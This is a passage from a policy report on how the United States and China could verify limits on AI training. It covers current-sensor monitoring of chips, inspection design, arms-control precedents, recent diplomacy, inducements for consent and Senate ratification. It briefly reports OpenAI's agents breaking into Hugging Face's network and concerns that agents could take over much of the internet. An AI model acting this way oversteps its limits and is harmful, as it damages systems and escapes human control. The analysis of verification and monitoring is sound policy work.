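One of the least revealing methods did well in an experiment published in November. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current flowing into an AI chip for 23.4 hours, using a coil that senses current from outside the wire. He fitted a detection program to the current from permitted work (idling and running finished models), then tested whether it could detect prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways.

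The program flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training. When the chip switched between training and permitted work, it caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These results make power measurements look more useful than Scher and Thiergart expected, though a well-resourced state would try more than five disguises. At the same false-alarm rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would also raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of monitors raising alarms at the same time, as would happen during a large run.

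The recording of permitted work is a more serious weakness. If the host secretly trains a model while making it, the program will treat training as normal and can miss it later. Someone would have to confirm what the chips were doing during the recording, probably by examining the code or controlling the machines. The sensor might therefore require one quite revealing visit at the start, even though it reveals very little in daily use.

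Tests on larger equipment have begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the hardware company's pilot, which combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so its results should be more informative than a developer's own.

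The field is still young. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a report on an early workshop in Berkeley, called verification "an orphaned problem" because nobody had agreed on who should do what. By May 2026, interest had grown enough that a workshop on evidence about AI systems attracted more than 100 researchers and engineers (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026).

### Who would build the devices

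A tap in a rival's data centre could spy on it or damage its chips. The host would therefore want to build the tap itself, and the inspecting side would refuse, fearing that the host's version would hide cheating. Baker and colleagues propose one simple design that both governments examine and perhaps develop together. Each host could scan the devices and take a random sample of them apart. Publishing the design would make it easier to trust but easier to fool, so they suggest keeping some tests secret.

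The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem by trying out their instruments together. They had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and doubted it could measure Soviet tests accurately. American officials wanted to measure the size of each explosion by burying a cable nearby and recording how fast the shock wave crushed it. Soviet officials preferred seismometers, which work from far away and require much less access.

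In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each country exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while the other's scientists took measurements there. In 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules that provided for both methods, and the treaty took effect that December.

Amodo cites the 1988 experiment as a model for AI. A first joint test could use a small cluster and a model whose weights are already public, such as DeepSeek-V3, so that both sides could learn what the equipment records without revealing secrets. The test would not show that either side would later allow the equipment into its most advanced data centres. The 1988 experiment also had an easier purpose, because the United States and the Soviet Union had already signed a treaty and knew exactly what they needed to measure.

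Panda and McKeon advise doing the technical work now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely, and propose an expert exchange on verification. They want AI and nuclear specialists to talk to each other more, because diplomats still have to turn even the best technical work into a lasting agreement. Such an exchange would be cheap and expose little, so either government could allow it without committing itself to inspections.

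Twelve American, Chinese and European researchers wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The Safe AI Forum, an organisation that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published it on 24 November. The paper describes three complementary approaches to verification, which are oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Broadly, oversight includes inspectors and audits, cryptography can supply proof, and infrastructure means monitoring equipment in chips and data centres.

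Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. They acknowledge that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and contact with governments and companies. The paper shows that scholars in both countries can discuss verification in the same terms, but it does not commit either government to any of the methods.

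### Before the tools are ready

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines simpler ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, all of which could be in place in about a year. Avellar and Grunewald designed these checks for American export controls but think they could also help monitor an international agreement. China would probably object if American officials ran them, as it objected to chip tracking.

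More ambitious tools will take longer. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of secure processor in under two years, then attach it to existing AI chips to check the chips' work. Baker and colleagues don't say when their technical layers would be ready, but they expect that states could get around them until research makes substantial progress. Until then, inspectors would need the most physical access, at a time when neither government has any experience with the other's inspectors.

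Closing data centres would be another way to manage without the tools. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, writes in the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The new tools would then let the data centres reopen. Inspectors can confirm, without learning any secrets, that a building is using almost no power, so a shutdown would expose less than monitoring. But it would also stop all the legal work in the building, and few governments would accept that to avoid a visit.

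### Sites that nobody has declared

Taps, sensors and trusted clusters work only where inspectors know there are chips. To find other chips, Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples from the factory until their owners destroy them, and using whistleblowers and intelligence. Chips sold before an agreement would be harder to trace, and smuggled chips harder still. Satellites could miss an underground or underwater data centre, or a project that a government had split among many small sites.

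*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, estimates from a single analysis that outsiders can detect a site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s. It says deliberate concealment needs more research, and it does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. It also says legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles may arise before technical ones.

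Better devices would therefore make routine visits to declared data centres less revealing, but they would help much less with challenge inspections, because the visit itself can reveal what a secret building is for.

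## What Washington and Beijing have agreed since 2024 and what might buy consent

Better instruments would help only if both governments wanted an agreement that needed them. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI several times since 2024 and made a few promises. As far as published accounts show, they have never discussed inspecting each other's data centres.

### What the two governments have accepted

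The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They produced no joint statement or joint project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, although both sides called them constructive. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

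Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts. Both governments included the promise in their summaries of the meeting, which makes it their clearest commitment to each other on AI. It was also easy to make, because neither government had shown any wish to let a machine decide, and neither could check the other's promise without inspecting its nuclear command system, which no state would open to a rival.

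Official talks then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but he gave no agenda, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" and that he expected them to start within four to eight weeks, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first session took place only in September.

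On 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. China's summary of the talks listed AI among the subjects but left out the proposal. Six days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident.

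The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ more. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication about safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions.

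The promises have become broader and vaguer since Lima, moving from nuclear weapons to military decisions to AI in general. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the military promise would work. The two countries also described their 2022 audit agreement differently, and American inspectors still read the files, so differing accounts need not prevent inspection. But that agreement had a signed text with procedures, and nothing comparable exists for AI. Neither government has therefore reached even signing, the first degree of acceptance.

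### What China has asked for

China's official position emphasises sovereignty and equal treatment. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, calls on countries to respect each other's sovereignty when they supply AI products and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. An inspection agency made up of American allies, like the one Belfield expects, would be such a group. The initiative also supports talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, so Beijing does not object to international rules in principle.

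Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai set out more detailed conditions on 14 May, during Trump's visit. She does not speak for the government, but scholars like her help shape the debate in China. Her first condition is reciprocity. The two countries could exchange incident reports and methods for evaluating models, she writes, but China would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews or compliance rules that the United States wrote alone. She would also limit cooperation to serious dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, and she warns against using security as a reason to restrict civilian AI or cloud services. Her last condition is that poorer countries have a part in global rules.

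Cai's list of exchanges does not include inspections. Her wording is compatible with them if Chinese officials help write the rules, as they did for the audit files, but not with a one-sided scheme like the Chip Security Act.

Other Chinese specialists prefer narrow cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggests joint exercises and better communication about incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to extend the Lima promise to other nuclear powers and to agree on "red lines" for AI in nuclear command. A few go much further. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Zeng Yi, an AI expert, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments.

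The Chinese government has been less receptive in public. When the heads of American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as "fearmongering". *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) attributes this response partly to fear that Washington wants to hold back China's economy. Singer thinks the government's position may change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

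Cold War precedents may also appeal less in Beijing than American writers assume. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall, who supports a deal, recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." A Chinese official who thinks this way would see the INF Treaty as a concession by a state that collapsed four years later.

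### What Americans have asked for

The Trump administration objects to international control on grounds of sovereignty, much as China does. In Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A foreign inspector with a right of entry would be a clear example of what he opposes. Bessent wants more openness between the two countries but says American companies must keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models.

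Some senators have pressed for more access to China without offering any in return. Tom Cotton's bill would track the location of exported chips, and Rick Scott complained that American auditors were still seeing too little of Chinese companies.

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of the leading AI developers signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They wrote that their companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would pose serious risks, according to the think tank IFP (2026). IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which would put verification on the official agenda.

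Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wants to slow AI development, and proposes three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). First, each company would give independent evaluators such as METR the same access as an employee, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. The steps need not happen strictly in this order, but only the first is under way, and it gives no access to anyone from a rival state.

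*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues for talking to China about AI without signing anything. It bases its case on two earlier treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the great powers' battleships until Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw and began to build freely, leaving the others with fleets designed around limits that Japan no longer observed. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street expects an AI treaty to fail in both ways, because a lawful AI project looks the same as an unlawful one and AI has no equivalent of a battleship's tonnage to measure.

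Neither treaty provided for inspectors, so the examples count more against unverified promises than against promises backed by inspection. The Soviet case even supports inspection. R Street's claim about tonnage is also too strong for some limits, because inspectors can count chips and may be able to measure large training runs. The Japanese case is harder to answer, because inspectors cannot stop a state from leaving openly, and a state that leaves may already have learned a great deal from inspecting its rival.

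### The problem of unequal positions

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in total computing power at about ten to one. As the leader, the United States has more secrets that an inspection could expose. China fears instead that the agreement will keep it behind.

Suppose American models are eight months ahead. If both countries stop training better models for two years, China will still be eight months behind when they start again. If both may train up to the level of the best American model but no further, China can catch up while American companies wait. The first rule favours the United States and the second favours China, although inspectors might do much the same work under either.

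Here the American proposals conflict with what China is likely to accept. Amodei wants to gain time without sacrificing the American lead. But in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Lawfare, 2026), the academics Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that Beijing will reject any deal that puts it permanently in second place. If they are right, an agreement has to let China close at least part of the gap, or give it something valuable enough to make up for staying behind.

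The United States could slow down somewhat without an agreement. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American restraint would also slow China, partly because Chinese companies would get less help from the most capable American models. To the extent that this is true, Washington has less to lose from moving first and less need to buy Chinese consent in the early stages, though it would still want inspections before accepting a long pause.

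### Six possible inducements

Proposals for winning consent combine rewards, threats and changes in how each government sees the danger.

| Inducement | What the United States gains | What China gains | Objection it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal inspection rights | Access to Chinese data centres | The same access in America, and equal status | Sovereignty, in part |
| Chips or looser export controls | Access to Chinese data centres | More computing power | None, but it compensates China |
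| A threat of "throttling" | Access without giving up chips | An end to the threat | None |
| Shared benefits and safety research | Knowledge of risks in Chinese models | American expertise, and equal status | Sovereignty, in part |
| Measures that expose little | Early warning and experience | The same | All three, for as long as exposure stays low |
| A shock | Protection from a danger it now takes seriously | The same | None, but secrets seem less important |

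### Equal rights and equal numbers

Equal inspection rights would meet Cai's first condition and let each government tell its public that the other had matched every concession. They helped make the INF Treaty acceptable. But "equal" could mean an equal number of inspections or an equal share of sites, and these are very different when the two countries' industries are unequal.

Suppose the United States has 100 large data centres and China has ten, in line with the estimate of relative computing power. If each side may visit ten sites a year, the Americans can see every Chinese site, while the Chinese can see a tenth of the American ones. If Chinese inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 10% chance that year of visiting the one American site where a secret training run was under way. If each side may instead visit a fifth of the other's sites, the Americans host 20 visits and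 the Chinese host two. China could call the first rule unfair, and American senators could say the same about the second.

An AI agreement could copy the INF Treaty's equal quotas of short-notice visits and add visits for very large clusters. Equal inspection rights would not reduce the risk of leaks, however, and an American company whose training methods leaked would gain little from knowing that a Chinese company had run the same risk. China probably would not consent without equal rights, but they may make American companies more reluctant to accept inspections.

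### Chips in return for inspection

China wants advanced chips and the United States controls many of them, so a trade seems natural. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening export controls in exchange for a safety pact, as Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports. Inspectors could start with the chips supplied under the deal, since the seller would know how many it had shipped and where.

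Many Americans reject the idea. Singer rejects it outright, and Anthropic warns against making it easier for China to catch up. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls were not part of the September talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including for foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Domino Theory, counters that denying China technology will make safety talks harder.

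Washington has also traded some of this bargaining power for revenue. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it approved sales of the stronger H200 (Bauerle Danzman, 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). Chinese buyers have since ordered few H200s, which Bessent attributes to China's effort to build its own chips. Access to the H200 will therefore not persuade China to admit inspectors. Washington would have to offer better chips, which it is least willing to sell.

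The other weakness is timing, because China could stop the inspections after receiving the chips, and the United States could not take the chips back. Delivering them in instalments, after each round of inspections, would reduce the loss. Renting China computing power from data centres abroad would be safer still, because the owner could cut off access within minutes, but Chinese companies would have to trust a foreign owner with their data. Either way, China would gain computing power that can be used for training, which the agreement is meant to limit.

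### The threat of throttling

Goldstein and Salib conclude that, because China fears coming second, the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. The most obvious target is computing power. Washington could cut off legal chip sales, further restrict rented computing power and press its allies to stop supplying chip-making equipment. It could also threaten trade more widely.

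Pressure has worked before. The threat of delisting helped to open Chinese companies' audit files, and it had a clear end point because companies kept their listings once inspectors had access. A threat over AI would need to come with a promise that restrictions would end, or at least get no worse, if China accepted inspections. Chinese officials have reason to doubt that promise, since the United States has repeatedly tightened its controls for reasons unrelated to inspection.

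The threat would also lose force each time Washington carried out part of it, because controls encourage China to make its own chips. China can retaliate too, because American manufacturers need its rare-earth metals. The two presidents left the dispute over those metals unresolved in Shenzhen.

More fundamentally, auditors wanted to see a past year's records, while AI inspectors would examine what both armies consider a source of future power. A government may give up more trade to protect that. The demand would also confirm the belief, evident in the "fearmongering" reply, that talk of AI safety is a way to contain China. A threat might bring Chinese officials into negotiations but make them more suspicious of any proposal. It would work best alongside equal inspection rights, so that Beijing could present the result as a two-sided deal.

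### Shared benefits and safety research

The NPT offered states without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear technology. An AI agreement could similarly offer access to advanced models for medicine or science, or joint research on safety. Sun suggests working together on climate change and public health. Singer proposes starting with tests for extreme risks, and considers China a more serious partner than it was in 2024. The Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for such risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's.

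Such research would give each country a better idea of what the other's models can do, and would let Chinese scientists take part as equals. But some of it is dangerous to share, because attackers can also use techniques that make a model misbehave in a test. Singer would therefore bar the two sides from exchanging methods for extracting sensitive data or specialised biological knowledge. He also wants American companies involved, to prevent accidental leaks of trade secrets.

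The offer of joint research is probably not valuable enough to persuade China to accept intrusive inspection. Chinese scientists can already read much of the published research, and Chinese companies build good models without American help. Access to the best American models would be worth more, but in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want to keep both that subject and export controls out of the talks. Joint research may be more useful for developing inspection methods that both sides trust than as an incentive to accept them.

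### Starting with measures that expose little

The incident channel is part of this approach, the only one of the six that both governments have begun to try. MacCarthy and Schonander would limit the dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiations. A Chinese version of the argument, published in China Daily with the line "cooperation is not a concession", would limit cooperation to shared risks such as cybercrime and attacks by non-state actors.

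Even an incident report can reveal a country's AI capabilities. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a hospital network instead of Hugging Face, Washington might have had to tell Beijing what an unreleased American model could do. The channel is therefore a small test of whether each government will consent to such disclosures. A government gains some credibility if it reports an incident that the other side already knew about from its own intelligence. A missing report would prove less, because the two governments have not published a definition of an incident, and either could say that the event did not count.

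These measures are acceptable because they expose little, but that also limits what they can lead to. Kratsios and R Street support dialogue because it does not bind the United States, and they would oppose the next step if it did. The two governments could exchange messages for ten years without learning whether either would open a data centre to inspectors. A better sequence would include a little access early, to test whether both governments would accept it. For instance, a few inspectors from each country could count chips at one commercial site in the other.

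### A shock that changes both sides' minds

A serious accident could make a government value an agreement much more than the secrets that inspections would expose. In the worked example at the start, the host would have accepted the inspections it refused if it had valued the agreement twice as much, as it might after an accident.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how this might begin. The incident and the growing speed at which AI helps to build new AI convinced Amodei that companies must slow down. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. But the incident did not persuade either government to accept limits. Washington proposed an alert system, and Beijing complained of fearmongering. Persuading them would probably take a worse incident, or one that also happened in China.

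Even a severe shock may lead first to agreements without inspectors. In 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed a nuclear test ban that needed no inspectors. American inspectors did not check Soviet missiles until 1988. AI is developing too quickly for inspections to wait that long.

The forum post *The scramble* predicts that a president in an AI emergency would have no time to build an expert bureaucracy and would have to use whatever methods existed. That would mean visits by people, the most intrusive method, when suspicion was greatest. The accident could also divide the two countries. Xiao warns that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, in which case it would be unlikely to admit the other's inspectors. Preparing methods and agreeing on lists of inspectors beforehand would make cooperation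 more likely, and little would be lost if the emergency never came.

### Two-thirds of the Senate

An American president who made a deal would still have to get it through the Senate. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s.

Arms control treaties have won less support in the Senate since the Cold War. The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 and START I by 93 to 6. The Chemical Weapons Convention passed with 74 votes, seven more than it needed, and New START with 71, six more than it needed. In 1999 senators rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, partly because critics doubted that anyone could verify it. An AI treaty would face the same doubt, and companies and intelligence agencies would object to the inspections that might remove it. Senators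 could also approve a treaty with conditions that weakened the inspections, as they did with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, which is how Washington handled the audit inspections and export checks in China. But an agreement that put Chinese inspectors in American data centres would go much further. American law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress before the government commits itself to limit its armed forces or weapons in a militarily significant way, and lawyers would argue over whether this covers limits on military AI. Congress would probably have to act anyway, because inspectors would need legal authority to enter private buildings without the owners' consent. An ordinary act needs only a majority in each house, though opponents in the Senate can usually block it unless 60 senators vote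 to end debate.

Executive agreements are also easier for the next president to abandon. Trump left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which Obama never submitted to the Senate as a treaty. Senate approval would only partly reassure China, since Trump also withdrew from the INF Treaty without asking the Senate.

China's leaders have no comparable obstacle at home. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties and does not defy the Communist Party's leadership. Xi could therefore promise inspections with more confidence than an American president. He would also have good reason to keep Chinese data centres closed to inspectors until the US Congress had voted. The two countries solved this timing problem in 1997 by ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same day.
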